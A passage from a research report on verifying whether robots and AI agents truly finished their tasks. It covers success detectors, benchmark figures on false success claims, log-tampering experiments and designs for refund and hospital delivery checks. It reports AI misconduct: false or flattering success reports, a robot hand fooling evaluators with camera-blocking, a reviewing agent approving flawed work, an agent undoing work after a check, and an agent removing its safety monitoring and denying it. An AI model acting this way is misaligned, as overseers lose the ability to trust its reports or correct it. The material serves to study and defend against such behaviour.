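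The robot also affects what the sensors record. Many robots carry a camera on the wrist, so the view depends on where the arm goes, and a robot can block a fixed camera by moving in front of it. A physical result may not last. If a cup tips over a minute after the robot lets go, a photograph taken at the moment of release will still show a finished task.

Many experiments therefore use simulators, where the software stores the exact state of every object. Researchers can hide this information from the agent and use it for a state check afterwards. Researchers call agents embodied if they act through a physical or simulated body.

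### A grasp that only looked right

OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017) describes an early case in which a simulated robot hand gained approval for a grasp it had not made. People watched pairs of short video clips and chose the clip closer to the goal. Software inferred a reward from their choices, and reinforcement learning trained the robot to earn more of it. In one task, the robot was supposed to grasp an object but learned to place its hand between the object and the camera, which made it appear to be holding the object.

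The evaluators saw only the camera's view, so training reinforced the pose that looked right from there. OpenAI fixed the problem by adding thick white lines to the scene, which helped the evaluators judge depth. A second camera at the side might also have shown that the pose was wrong.

### Reaching the goal and reporting it

*Done, But Not Sure* (May 2026) introduces VIGIL, a test that scores an agent's work separately from its report. It has 1,000 tasks in simulated homes, split evenly among eight types. In the simplest, the agent must click on or approach a visible object, find one that is out of view, or report whether something is open or on. Harder tasks combine steps, such as finding a fridge and opening it, or moving an obstacle out of the way first.

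At each step, the agent gets one first-person image and no message about whether its last action worked. It has between 5 and 40 steps, depending on the task, and must finish by submitting a report with a status such as "success", "fail" or "open". The software then calculates two scores. W is 1 if the final state meets the goal. B is 1 if W is 1 and the agent has submitted a report that matches the state. Averaged over all tasks, W − B is the share in which the agent reached the goal but did not report it correctly.

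The researchers tested 20 models and analysed ten of them in detail.

| Model | Goal reached (W) | Reached and correctly reported (B) | Share of reached goals with no report | False claims of success | Share of false claims made with no progress |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 57.7% | 56.4% | 0.7% | 225 | 80% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 46.7% | 37.8% | 15.4% | 165 | 75% |
| Doubao-Seed-1.8 | 40.4% | 37.1% | 4.2% | 353 | 88% |
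| Qwen3.5-27B | 42.0% | 36.2% | 10.7% | 219 | 77% |
| Qwen3-VL-32B (thinking mode) | 30.7% | 26.4% | 6.8% | 260 | 65% |
| GPT-5.4 | 29.2% | 24.7% | 1.4% | 302 | 72% |
| MiMo-Embodied-7B | 29.5% | 21.3% | 19.0% | 198 | 81% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 25.2% | 21.1% | 6.0% | 650 | 88% |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 39.2% | 18.9% | 42.3% | 153 | 86% |
| InternVL3.5-38B | 39.9% | 17.4% | 50.4% | 49 | 84% |

Doubao-Seed-1.8 and InternVL3.5-38B reached the goal about equally often, but Doubao reported it correctly more than twice as often. In 201 of the 399 tasks where InternVL reached the goal, it never submitted a report, usually because it kept moving around the house until it ran out of steps. Agents that reported correctly took an average of one or two steps to do so after reaching the goal, so slow reporting alone doesn't explain InternVL's failures.

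Claude Sonnet 4, by contrast, falsely claimed success in 650 of the 1,000 tasks. In 88% of those cases it had made no measurable progress, meaning it had not moved closer to the target, changed the relevant object or met any other part of the goal. Its gap between W and B was only 4.1 points because it seldom reached the goal and so had few successes to leave unreported.

The counts also give a rough estimate of how far a principal could trust a claim of success. Excluding tasks that asked about an object's state, about 81% of Claude Sonnet 4's success claims were false, compared with 66% for GPT-5.4 and 33% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. Some models rarely reported their failures. Gemini submitted a report on about 243 of the 423 tasks it had not completed, and 225 of those reports claimed success.

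B would make a poor training reward because it gives both honest failures and false successes a score of zero. An agent can also raise B by claiming success every time. When the researchers replaced every final report with "success", InternVL's score rose from 17.4% to 29.1% and Qwen3-VL-32B's from 18.9% to 28.9%. The other eight models' scores fell, partly because "success" is a wrong answer to a question such as whether the microwave is open.

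Some reports are wrong because the model misunderstood the answer format. RoboBrain2.5-4B, one of the other ten models, had the object in view at the end of 94.4% of the tasks about an object's state but scored zero on them, because it answered only "success" or "fail" instead of giving a state such as "open" or "on".

### Telling the robot when an action fails

The researchers also tested whether agents reported badly because they didn't know their actions had failed. After each action, the agent received feedback from the software on whether it was too far from the object and whether something had blocked its path. Real robots can often get this information from their own sensors. The feedback didn't include whether the agent had reached the goal.

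Gemini 3.1 Pro benefited most. Its W rose by 13.9 points and its B by 13.0, so it correctly reported most of the additional goals it reached. Claude Sonnet 4's rate of false reports fell by 23 points, but its B rose by only 0.9, and it more often ran out of steps without reporting. InternVL's results barely changed. Better feedback about actions therefore helps an agent that already reports well, but it may not help other agents recognise that they have finished.

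The instructions already told agents not to report success merely because it looked plausible. Removing those lines changed B by at most 4.8 points for the 20 open-weight model configurations the researchers retested. By contrast, honesty prompts had a large effect in Xu and colleagues' tests of software agents, but those tests used different models and wording. All the VIGIL tasks ran in one simulator, and the models date from 2025 and early 2026, so the rates may not apply to newer models or real robots.

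### Believed and actual success in a simulated household

In *From Language to Action*, Shaji, Huppertz and colleagues (2026) avoided the need to interpret images by giving a simulated robot written descriptions of nearby objects and their locations, taken directly from the simulator. A language model controlled the robot through tools for looking around, moving, grabbing and placing. To finish, the model called a tool named "End-Task" and reported success or failure.

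One task was to put a mug, a box and a cube on a shelf unit. The other was to swap the mug and the cube, which required putting one of them in a temporary place because the robot could hold only one object at a time. The table shows how often the final state was correct.

| Model | Runs of the placing task | Actual success | Runs of the swapping task | Actual success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 84 | 100% | 81 | 44.4% |
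| Claude Sonnet 4 | 18 | 100% | 16 | 100% |
| Qwen3 Coder | 400 | 80% | 320 | 66.2% |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 311 | 100% | 306 | 75.5% |

DeepSeek reported success in every run, so it was wrong about 75 of its 306 swaps, and its reports gave no information about which swaps had worked. GPT-4.1 and Qwen3 Coder also overestimated their success. Claude had no failures in 16 swaps, so the experiment can't show whether it would have reported a failure honestly. That result is also compatible with a true failure rate as high as about 17%.

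The other models had far more runs, but every run started with the same layout. Hundreds of repetitions therefore give a fairly precise success rate for that room but little evidence about other rooms. Shaji and colleagues also ran compressed versions of Qwen and DeepSeek on their own computers, and the compression may have made these models less accurate.

The object descriptions were accurate, so perception errors can't explain why models wrongly judged tasks finished. A model could have called the tool for looking around before ending the task and compared the result with its instructions. Some models even refused to start because they treated the task as already finished. The researchers counted a run as a failure after ten such refusals in a row.

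False reports could also affect later tasks. The robot saved each report in a searchable memory, labelled with the model's own assessment of whether it had succeeded. As these memories accumulated, Qwen's success rate on the swapping task fell slightly. Shaji and colleagues suspect that wrongly labelled memories caused this, but did not compare them with correctly labelled ones. They recommend that a person or a separate model check each report before the robot stores it.

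### How visual success detectors work

Developers can't check a real robot's report against simulator state, so they often use a vision-language model, which processes images and text, to judge the result. They use these judgements to score robots, select training data, give rewards in reinforcement learning and decide whether a robot should try again.

RoboJev, a detector that Chen (2026), in *RoboJev*, built from an existing vision-language model, takes a written instruction and ten images spread evenly across the attempt. If the robot has other cameras, it also takes the final image from each. The model then gives one score, z₁, to the answer "true" and another, z₀, to "false". The estimated probability of success is

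p = exp((z₁ + b₁)/T) / [exp((z₀ + b₀)/T) + exp((z₁ + b₁)/T)]

where b₀ and b₁ are fixed corrections and T controls how confident the result is. Chen set T to 0.9. If the corrections are zero and "true" scores 2 points more than "false", the probability of success is about 90%.

Images from earlier in an attempt help RoboJev judge the final result. On unfamiliar robots and labs, its AUROC was 0.890 with the full set of images and 0.776 with only the last image from each attempt. The earlier images may show, for instance, that an object hidden in the last image fell outside the box.

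Researchers often report balanced accuracy, the average of the share of successes a detector accepts and the share of failures it rejects. Random guessing gives 50%, whatever the mix of successes and failures. *FailBench* (Navasardyan, Danielyan and Davtyan, 2026) used this measure to compare 13 detectors on 2,197 robot attempts from 14 public sources. The table compares some of its results with those from RoboJev and from *Guardian* (2025), which introduced another detector.

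| Detector | Attempts it judged | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| RoboJev | 268 by the same model of robot as in part of its training | 95.2% |
| RoboJev | 459 from unfamiliar labs and robots | 78.2% |
| The model RoboJev started from | The same 459 | 79.4% |
| Guardian | Mostly test sets from its own developers | About 84% |
| Guardian | FailBench | 63% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | FailBench | 77% |
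| Gemini 3 Flash | Assembly tasks in FailBench | 60% |

As at Miss Fresh, a poor detector can still have high accuracy. RoboFAC-7B, a specialised detector, had a published accuracy of 80.6%, but about 80% of the attempts in that test were failures, so a detector that always answered "failure" would have done about as well. On a balanced set in FailBench, RoboFAC-7B labelled all 30 failures and 28 of the 30 successes as failures.

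An accepted attempt is more likely to be a success if the robot succeeds often. In its developers' tests, Guardian accepted 91% of successful attempts and rejected 76% of failed ones. At those rates, about 97% of the attempts it accepts are successes if the robot succeeds 90% of the time, but only 79% are if it succeeds half the time. The results from FailBench make it doubtful that Guardian's acceptance and rejection rates would hold elsewhere.

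### Unfamiliar scenes, hidden contact and extra cameras

RoboJev did much worse on unfamiliar robots and labs, where its special training gave it no advantage over the original model. The average gap between its predicted probability of success and the actual success rate also rose, from 3.2 to 14.8 percentage points. A firm that accepts every attempt with a probability above 95% would therefore need to recheck that threshold after moving the robot to a new site.

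Navasardyan and colleagues compared five specialised detectors with the general models their developers had started from. All five did worse, some slightly and some substantially. A detector can learn features of one lab that are useless elsewhere. Good results in simulation may not hold in the real world either, since the differences between detectors were larger in the real-world data.

Physical contact was the hardest to judge. Detectors usually detected when a robot moved the wrong object, but often missed a gripper that closed on nothing or a part that stopped just short of its slot. No detector exceeded 60% balanced accuracy on assembly tasks, where such details occupy only a few pixels. Navasardyan and colleagues had Gemini 3 Flash first find the relevant part of the image, then judge a crop of it. This raised its average from 77.3% to 79.7%, correcting 223 mistakes but introducing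 160 new ones.

More cameras can help when one view is blocked. *Gemini Robotics 1.5* (2025) gives the example of moving a pack of biscuits from a basket to a shelf beside a blue bowl, where no single camera provides enough information. But the detector has to combine the views correctly. In one FailBench attempt, grapes appeared inside the gripper from one angle, while two other cameras showed them still on the table. Gemma-4-31B received all three views and wrongly answered "success".

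More generally, when the evidence was unclear, Gemma often wrote that it was unsure and then accepted the attempt anyway. In another case, a robot dropped an apple before reaching a bowl, but Gemma wrote that the apple was clearly visible in the bowl. Its wrong answers also contained longer reasoning than its right ones, averaging 1,868 characters compared with 1,464, so asking for longer reasoning is unlikely to fix the problem. The researchers found these patterns by reading a small, unsystematic selection of cases from one model, and other detectors may fail differently.

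Combining detectors helped very little. A majority vote of the three best detectors scored 78%, while the best single detector in that comparison scored 76%. The vote scored only 55% on assembly, and it cost about three times as much to run.

A video doesn't always show whether a robot finished its task. A person labelled 200 public robot videos for Chen and found 65 too ambiguous to score. RoboJev was right about 93.3% of the other 135, but that figure doesn't measure how it would handle the ambiguous ones. A detector in real use needs a way to request another view or a human inspection, because forcing a yes-or-no answer when evidence is missing leads to false acceptances and false rejections.

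### Tracking progress in newer robot models

Google's robot models combine success detection with planning. In *Gemini Robotics-ER 1.6*, Graesser and Xu (2026) write that success is hard to detect because of hidden objects, poor lighting, ambiguous instructions and the need to combine views from overhead and wrist cameras. The July 2026 successor, Gemini Robotics ER 2, checks continuous video for spills, slips and misalignments that still images might miss.

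Hansen and Xu (2026), in *Introducing Gemini Robotics ER 2*, report that the model put video frames in the correct fifth of a task's progress 57.4% of the time, compared with 20% for random guessing. Even a perfect score would not show that the model can tell when a task is finished, because the top fifth runs from 80% to 100% and so includes unfinished tasks.

The model did better at finding when something happened, such as when a cup became full, with 91.3% accuracy and an average error of 0.96 seconds. Google's developer guide *Video understanding* recommends this method for verifying success and deciding when to start the next step. But asking when a task finished assumes that it did, so a developer should also ask whether it finished.

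Speed also matters, because the scene can change while the model processes it. *Gemini Robotics 1.5* therefore tests success detection both with unlimited time and with the model's delay counted in the score. A slow detector may be adequate for checking a finished delivery but not for stopping a robot in time when it is pouring coffee.

### What a robot's joints can reveal

A robot can also check its work without a camera by measuring the positions and speeds of its joints. *How Visible Are Silent Manipulation Failures?* (Bedi, 2026) tested how many errors such data can reveal. A simulated two-armed robot passed a cube from one arm to the other or inserted a peg into a socket. Bedi varied the objects' positions and friction so that some attempts failed naturally, then kept, for each task, 500 attempts that had passed the robot's own simple check.

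That check, based only on joint data, had wrongly accepted 238 of the 500 cube transfers and 159 of the 500 insertions. Bedi then trained one detector on more detailed joint data and another on the final camera image.

| Task | False successes caught from joint data | False successes caught from the camera |
|---|---|---|
| Passing the cube | 97% | 99% |
| Inserting the peg | 65% | 94% |

A dropped or misplaced cube changes the load on the arm, which affects how the joints move, but a peg that stops just outside its socket may have almost no effect on joint movement. For insertions, the joint detector also rejected 19% of the real successes, compared with 1% for the camera detector.

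The joint results are probably too optimistic, as Bedi acknowledges. The simulator added no sensor noise, and some of the differences the detector used were only about one part in a thousand, so ordinary measurement errors on a real robot could hide them. The camera detector's task was also easy, because it only had to locate a coloured object in a clean computer-generated image.

Still, Bedi's camera detector did far better at insertion than the general detectors did at assembly in FailBench. Bedi trained it for one task with one camera, and the data were simulated, so the two results aren't directly comparable. They do suggest considering a dedicated check for a factory robot that repeats one job, though a household robot can't have one for every possible request.

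### Listening for a drone's delivery

Sensors can also be separate from the robot. In *Acoustic Drone Package Delivery Detection*, Marcoux and Grondin (2026) used the sound of a drone's propellers to detect when it released a package. They wanted to help prisons find smuggled goods, but a delivery firm could use the same method to check a drone's own delivery record.

A drone with a package has to spin its propellers faster to stay in the air. Each propeller produces a tone with a frequency of

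BPF = N × ω

where N is the number of blades and ω is the number of rotations per second. A two-blade propeller turning 100 times a second therefore produces a tone of 200 hertz. A neural network estimates this frequency for the two fastest propellers. The software then compares the frequencies before and after each moment, looking for the drop that occurs when the drone becomes lighter.

The method detected 96% of delivery frames (very short slices of the recording), with a false-positive rate of 8%. If the 8% applies to individual frames, a minute of flight without a delivery would produce about 150 false detections among 1,875 frames. Many would probably occur close together, but a firm would still need a rule for grouping detections before it counted any as a delivery.

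The test had only 29 cases, from 23 separate deliveries. By the paper's counts, six were recorded by microphones on the ground and the other 23 by a microphone on the drone, so the result is weaker evidence for an outside sensor than the headline figure suggests. Marcoux and Grondin also used a single drone and packages of 500 to 600 grams, about half the drone's weight. A lighter package would change the sound less, and wind or a sudden manoeuvre could produce a similar change.

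Even a perfect acoustic detector would show only that the drone had released its package. The package could have landed on a neighbour's roof instead of the customer's lawn. To confirm the delivery, the firm would also need the drone's position and evidence from the recipient.

### Handover from a delivery robot

A delivery robot could gather such evidence by carrying the goods in a locker that opens only with the recipient's code. A weight sensor under the goods could then confirm that someone had removed them. Each of these signals covers a different part of the handover. The following comparison is inferred from their basic design.

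| Signal | What it would show | What it would miss |
|---|---|---|
| Recipient's code | Someone with the code was present or had shared it | Whether that person took the goods |
| Compartment lock | The door opened and closed | Whether anything left the compartment |
| Weight sensor | The load became lighter by a certain amount | Who removed it, and whether it was the right item |

If a customer collects only one of two bags, the code and the lock would indicate a normal delivery, but the weight would be wrong. If a thief forces the door open, the weight would match a delivery, but the code would be missing. The firm should therefore record each signal separately, where the robot's software can't change it.

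These checks would also produce false rejections. A slope can disturb a weight reading, and a very light item's weight may fall within the sensor's normal error. A customer who gives the code may walk away without emptying the compartment, perhaps to fetch a bag. The robot should then keep the delivery open and ask for help instead of reporting success or failure. Field trials would need to measure how often each problem occurs.

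## A design for completion signals and what carries over from delivery

Every check in the experiments and field trials missed some kind of false report, so a principal needs several checks that fail for different reasons. One such design has eight steps. The principal writes down what "done" means, doesn't let the agent set the final status, reads the result through a channel the agent can't write to, and ties the evidence to one task. The recipient then confirms the result, the agent always has an honest way to report failure, and the principal audits a random sample and allows appeals. Research supports most of these steps individually, but no study covered here tested them all together.

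### Writing down what "done" means

An agent that sets its own standard tends to test whatever it has built. *Finding the Right Fit* examined 45 command-line tasks that one agent failed. In 35 of them, the agent finished with a report, and each time it stated that it had verified every requirement.

*Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (2026) describes an agent that had to create the same database indexes for new, rebuilt and recovered tables. Its two index tests passed and it reported "All tasks complete", but its code stopped before creating the indexes if the table already had a key that combined several columns. Of the unfaithful claims in the study, 235 (69.3%) overstated what the work had achieved. The largest group, 110 claims, presented unfinished requirements as complete.

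Zhao (2026), in *Auditable Claims about AI Agents*, lists what to specify before checking a claim: the policy and its version, the actions and period the claim covers, the records that would decide it and who writes them, and the rule for reaching a verdict. For the airline's $686 refund, the ledger comparison could serve as the rule. The airline would still have to set a deadline and name the payments team as the source of the ledger.

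Anthropic built a system in which one agent writes software and another tests it. Before any coding starts, the two agree on what counts as done. The list for one stage, a game's level editor, had 27 criteria. The principal should still approve such a list, because two agents that run on the same model may overlook the same requirement.

### Keeping the final status out of the agent's hands

The agent should be able to claim that a task is finished without closing it. A principal can have a different party set each status. Smyth and colleagues cite an analysis of 20,574 coding-agent sessions in which inaccurate self-reports made up 22.58% of the episodes of misaligned behaviour.

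| Status | Who or what can set it |
|---|---|
| Claimed | The agent |
| Not done | The agent, with a reason |
| Accepted | The checking software, after it reads the result |
| Undecided | The checking software, when a record is missing |
| Final | The checking software, after confirmation or the end of the appeal period |
| Reversed | A person, after an audit or appeal |

Anthropic's *Define outcomes*, the documentation for a commercial service, describes a similar separation. The user must supply written criteria, and a separate grader decides whether the work is satisfactory, needs revision or can't be graded against those criteria. The agent gets three rounds by default and at most 20. More rounds let the agent fix mistakes but also give bad work more chances to pass.

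A separate grader can still be too lenient. In early runs, Anthropic's testing agent found real problems but rationalized approving the work anyway, and making it stricter took several rounds of adjustment. *StateAct* (2026) withholds the agent's account from its checker, which sees only the original task and the machine, can't edit files, and rejects evidence that exists only in a side file the agent created. Withholding the account should help with the persuasive write-ups that misled Redwood Research's reviewing agents.

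### Reading the result through a separate channel

The checking software should use its own account to read the ledger, file or sensor, as in the ledger comparison for refunds. *Can Terminal Agents Trust Their Own Verification?* (2026) instructs agents to examine the real final file or system rather than a description, a copied output or an old log, and this rule suits outside checkers too.

If the evidence comes from the harness, the principal also has to consider who controls the harness. Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Hearsay*, audited 16 agent frameworks and found that in every one, only the harness wrote the record. They then made one harness omit the model's reply from its log in 14 runs and invent a sentence in another 14. Each log entry included a hash of the previous one (a hash chain), so any later edit would show. All 28 false logs passed verification, because nobody had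 edited them after the harness wrote them.

Dai and colleagues' remedy was to keep a second log outside the harness, recording the traffic with the model and every process the agent started. Comparing the two logs exposed 64 of 66 alterations in runs by a model from a new vendor, with no false alarms on 84 clean records. The comparison also showed that SWE-agent, a widely used harness, had left tool calls out of 19 of its 28 records even though no one had tampered with it.

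The second log needs to record both model traffic and processes. In 11 runs, a modified harness changed a failed test result to a pass before the model saw it, so the model traffic log contained the false result. The process log still had the test's original exit code, which exposed the change every time.

### Signed tool receipts

A tool receipt is a digitally signed record of one tool call that the model can't forge. *Tool Receipts, Not Zero-Knowledge Proofs* (Basu, 2026) describes a system in which the model requests a call and the surrounding software runs it. The software then writes a receipt with the tool's name, the time, and hashes of the input and output, and signs it with a secret key that the model can't access. When the model later reports a result, it cites the receipt's number, and the software checks the report against the receipt. This check can detect an invented call, which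 has no receipt, or a misreported result, such as a claim of five emails when the receipt recorded three.

Basu tested this on 1,800 constructed scenarios. The system caught 94.2% of invented tool calls and 87.6% of wrong counts. It wrongly flagged 4% of correct answers and added a delay of about 12 milliseconds. Basu reports an overall detection rate of 91%, but the rates for the six types of error, which were equally common, average 87%. Basu inserted the errors systematically, so real errors may be harder to catch.

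The published signature formula covers the hash of the output but not the separate count of results, so a firm that copies the design should also sign the count or recompute it from the stored output. *Epistemic Guard* (2026) adds two useful features: each receipt records separately whether a call ran and whether it succeeded, and the system offers no way to sign the model's own text. A model that imitated the receipts, as one model imitated its harness's text markers, would therefore produce only unsigned text.

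These receipts still require trust in whoever runs the agent. *Notarized Agents* (Figuera, 2026) proposes a protocol called Sello, in which the service that receives the call signs the receipt instead. A payment company would sign a record of the $686 refund, encrypt it so that only the agent's owner could read it, and publish it in a public log. Creating a receipt takes about 0.45 milliseconds, but Figuera reports that no service had adopted the protocol in 2026. An agent also leaves no receipts when it acts through services that don't use the protocol.

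A receipt can prove that a call took place and what it returned, but not that it was the right call. If two passengers have the same name and the agent refunds the wrong one, the receipt is still valid. The tool can also return wrong data. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a test in which agents flagged an explicit tool error in 91% of trials but a plausible wrong value in only 59%.

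### Append-only logs

A firm can store receipts in an append-only log, which accepts new entries but makes changes to old ones detectable. Many such logs use a Merkle tree. Software hashes each entry, then repeatedly hashes the results in pairs until one hash, called the root, remains. Changing any entry changes the root. The operator can prove that an entry is in the log by supplying only the few hashes that connect it to the root. *Right to History* (2026) cites a design in which a proof for a log of 80 million events is 3 kilobytes.

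*An Architecture for Trustworthy and Transparent Digital Supply Chains* (Birkholz, Delignat-Lavaud and colleagues, 2026) sets out an internet standard for services that run such logs. A dishonest party can still register a false statement but can't remove it later without being noticed. The standard covers software supply chains, and no equivalent for AI agents has emerged yet. In November 2026, IETF's *Supply Chain Integrity, Transparency, and Trust (scitt)* listed 39 related documents, many of them separate proposals for recording agents' actions.

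Someone outside the firm should hold copies of the root. *A Black Box for Agentic Processes* (2026) points out that a log under the operator's control can reveal tampering but still requires trust in the operator.

Even a log that nobody has altered can be incomplete. Zhao gives a hypothetical example in which an agent's signed log lists three external emails while the company's mail gateway shows four. Zhao also proves more generally that a log that could omit emails cannot by itself confirm that every email was approved. If the log shows only approved emails, the agent may have sent no others, or it may have sent an unapproved one and left it out. The log is identical in both cases, so any rule that confirms approval from the log alone would be wrong in the second. Confirmation requires an independent record that would show any extra email. Refuting the claim is easier, because one email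 without an entry in a complete approval log is enough.

### Hardware attestation

A customer may also want proof that a company ran the checking software it promised. A trusted execution environment is a protected area of a computer chip that runs sensitive code. *Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It* (2026) explains that such an environment also supports remote attestation, which proves to an outsider that the expected program is running there.

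*Hardware-rooted attestation for AI-agent evidence* (Sokolov, 2026) combined attestation with a record of an agent's action. As the computer starts, a chip stores hashes of the software the computer loads. The checker then sends a nonce, a random number used once, and the chip signs the stored hashes together with the nonce and a hash of the action's outcome. Sokolov's checker accepted a genuine report, detected a change that simulated a swapped model, and rejected both an old report and an altered outcome. The test used a software imitation of the chip, so it shows that the method can work but doesn't establish that any particular hardware is secure.

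Attestation also moves trust to the chip's manufacturer. *AMD SEV-SNP* (2026), a guide to one such technology, notes that it protects the environment, not the program inside. A refund checker that ignores wrong amounts would still get a valid attestation. The guarantee also excludes physical attacks, which researchers have carried out. An airline checking its own agent probably gets more from separate accounts and permissions, which are much simpler. Attestation becomes more useful when the customer doesn't trust the company that runs the agent.

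### Tying the evidence to one task

A nonce prevents someone from reusing old evidence, and the same idea works without special hardware. The principal gives each task a unique number and accepts only evidence that includes that number and was created after the task began. In Zhao's example, a person's approval names the email's recipient and contains a hash of the attachment, so the agent can't use the approval for another message.

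The timing of the check matters because a result can change after the evidence appears. The checker should read the state once the agent can no longer change it, or read it again later. Otherwise the agent could pass the check and then undo the work, as one browser agent did by logging in and immediately logging out.

### Confirmation, honest failure, audits and appeals

Recipients should confirm a result only once they have received its benefit. There were few false claims in telecom calls, where customers could see whether their phones worked, which suggests that waiting until recipients can check the result helps. For a refund, the firm should ask the customer after the money has had time to reach the card, and should not count silence as confirmation.

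The agent also needs a "not done" option with specific reasons, such as a broken tool, missing information or lack of permission. Couriers who feared a reprimand avoided using their equivalent option, so training should reward the agent more for using this option than for faking completion. Developers can also reward honesty separately, as OpenAI did with confessions. Some "not done" reports need checking too, or the agent may learn to give up on difficult tasks.

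Audits should happen later, on tasks that the principal picks at random and the agent can't predict. The auditor should use different evidence from the original check, such as a bank statement instead of the ledger.

Appeals can correct false rejections, but Miss Fresh's reviewers had too little information to judge the appeals they received. A reviewer therefore needs the original evidence and at least one new source. If a record is missing, Zhao recommends returning the verdict "undecidable" and naming the record that would have settled the matter. A lost log is a record-keeping fault and doesn't prove that the agent failed.

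A reversal should add an entry to the log and leave the original in place. It must also reach everyone who relied on the first decision, including other agents.

### What carries over from couriers

| Practice in delivery | Does it carry over? | Use with AI agents |
|---|---|---|
| Making honest failure cheaper than faking | Yes | Adjust training rewards, prompts and answer formats |
| Getting evidence from the recipient | Yes | The recipient can also be a software service that signs a receipt |
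| Checking the conditions of a report before accepting it | Yes | Let the agent dispute a refusal, but don't let it override the check, as Ele.me's couriers could |
| Random inspections | With changes | A discovered fault changes nothing until someone changes the model, prompt or permissions |
| Comparing workers with their colleagues | With changes | Compare model versions and kinds of task, since copies share faults |
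| Reputation | With changes | Attach it to a version of the model and its tools, not to an account |
| Secret detection rules | With changes | Limit retries and feedback, which can reveal the rule |
| Fines, dismissal and prosecution of the worker | No | Apply penalties to the companies that build and run the agent |

Prison terms like those in the DoorDash fraud can't deter a model, but a contract can make the company that supplies the agent pay when the agent falsely reports success. Reputation is harder to use because the same account may run on a different model tomorrow. Zhao suggests comparing the model, tool and control identifiers in each run's record with those the company has documented.

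Some faults do more harm when many copies of one model do the same work. A courier who misunderstands a rule affects one route, while a model that misreads a refund policy can repeat the error in thousands of conversations on the same day. However, a widespread fault soon appears in a random sample, and one correction can fix every copy.

Complete logging is much easier for software than for couriers with unreliable GPS. For some of their runs, Dai and colleagues calculate that the outside log needs only 1.08 times the space of the records it checks, though the version they stored took up 2.78 times as much.

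Unlike a delivery company, a firm using software agents can also rehearse tasks on a copy of its database. It can add invented customers and give the agent refund requests whose correct outcomes are known, including some that are impossible to complete. Restoring the copy after each run lets the firm compare two model versions on the same cases. Because a model may recognise a test, the cases should resemble recent real work, and the firm should still audit live tasks.

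An agent may be able to alter the software that checks it, which is its most serious difference from a courier. Ordinary couriers could enter false scans but could not rewrite the postal system, whereas one OpenAI agent removed a program's safety monitoring and denied doing so. The checker should run on a separate machine under an account the agent can't use, and a person should approve any change to it. Dai and colleagues enforced this separation by giving the two log writers different database permissions and sending all the agent's network traffic through the logging software. A firm can also submit a few known fakes each day to confirm that the checker still rejects them.

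### A refund service with 1,000 tasks a day

Suppose an airline's agents claim to have completed 1,000 refunds a day, of which 900 are correct and 100 are faulty. In 70 of the faulty cases, the refund is missing, is for the wrong amount, or goes to the wrong card. In another 16, the ledger looks right but the money never arrives. In the last 14, the money arrives but the customer wasn't entitled to it. These rates are assumptions, although the 10% rate of false claims is close to the 12% estimated from Advani's airline and retail calls.

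The ledger check catches all 70 faults of the kind it tests for. It also wrongly holds nine of the correct refunds (1%) because their rows appear late. It accepts the other 921 refunds, including 30 with faults it doesn't test for.

A few days later, the airline asks those 921 customers whether the money has arrived. Twelve of the 16 with missing money say it hasn't, as do nine who were paid but overlooked the payment on their statements. The customers who received money they weren't owed don't complain. This leaves 900 refunds that have passed both checks, of which 18, or 2%, are faulty.

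The airline then audits 100 of the 900 at random. On average it finds two faults, and its chance of finding at least one is about

1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰ = 87%

The exact figure is 88%, because the airline doesn't audit the same refund twice. Suppose a ledger check costs 1 cent, a message to a customer 5 cents, a staff review of a flagged refund $4 and a full audit $6.

| Check | Refunds checked | Faults caught | Correct refunds held | Daily cost | Cost per fault caught |
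|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ledger comparison | 1,000 | 70 | 9 | $326 | $4.66 |
| Customer confirmation | 921 | 12 | 9 | $130 | $10.84 |
| Random audit | 100 | 2 on average | 0 | $600 | $300 |

The ledger check pays for itself if an uncaught fault costs the airline more than $4.66. The audit is mainly useful for showing what kinds of faults occur, although it looks expensive by comparison and leaves an average of 16 faults a day undiscovered. In a five-day working week, it would find about ten faults, roughly eight of them refunds to customers who weren't entitled to one. The airline could then have software check eligibility before the agent can issue a refund, which might prevent most of these faults for a few cents each.

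Audits can also reveal that a model update has increased the share of faulty refunds. Suppose the airline investigates whenever it finds five or more faults in a day. If 2% of refunds are faulty, it will investigate on about 5% of days. If an update raises that share to 6%, it will investigate on about 72% of days. Even when the airline finds no faults in a day, the true rate could plausibly be as high as about 3%.

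### A hospital delivery robot

This design is for a hypothetical robot that carries medicines from a hospital's pharmacy to its wards. It applies the evidence on couriers and sensors, but a hospital would have to test it before relying on it. For one delivery, "done" means that a nurse on Ward 4 has pouch 5512, with its seal intact, by 2 p.m.

A pharmacist scans the pouch into a locked drawer, and the drawer records its weight. When the robot arrives, a fixed receiver on the ward detects it. The nurse's hospital phone displays a one-time code only after that detection, so the robot can't obtain the code in advance. The code opens the drawer, but the delivery isn't complete until the nurse takes the pouch and scans it at the ward's medicine cabinet. The hospital's order system then compares all the records before it marks the delivery as done, and the robot's planning software can only submit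 a claim that it is done.

| Evidence | Who or what controls it | What it shows |
|---|---|---|
| Detection on the ward | The hospital's network | The robot reached the ward |
| One-time code | The nurse | Someone with the nurse's phone opened the drawer |
| Fall in weight | A sensor that the planning software can't edit | An object of about the right weight left the drawer |
| Scan at the cabinet | The nurse, on the ward's equipment | The pouch with the right label reached the ward |

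A few tablets may weigh less than the sensor's margin of error, so the pharmacy could pack each pouch in a heavier reusable case. The sensor would then detect the case, and the seal and the scan would have to show what was inside.

| Problem | Status | Fallback |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody responds within five minutes | Not done | The robot alerts the ward and pharmacy, and a member of staff takes urgent medicine |
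| The drawer opens but its weight stays the same | Claim not accepted | The robot asks the nurse to check the drawer |
| The weight falls but no scan follows within ten minutes | Undecided | The senior nurse looks for the pouch |
| The drawer opens without a code | Undecided | The pharmacy and security staff investigate |
| The network or a sensor fails | Undecided | Staff open the drawer with a key and record who took the pouch |

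The key must always work, because a patient could be harmed if a faulty sensor keeps a medicine locked away. The pharmacy should later compare a random sample of deliveries, including those where someone used the key, with the ward's stock. Giving the medicine to the patient is a separate task and needs its own record.

### Research, advice and other tasks without a clear end

A database can't show whether advice is good. Anthropic's *Outcomes* gives the example of a research brief that looks finished but covers a topic thinly, misquotes a source or cites a press release instead of the original filing. In such a task, the principal can separate the parts with checkable results from those that need judgement.

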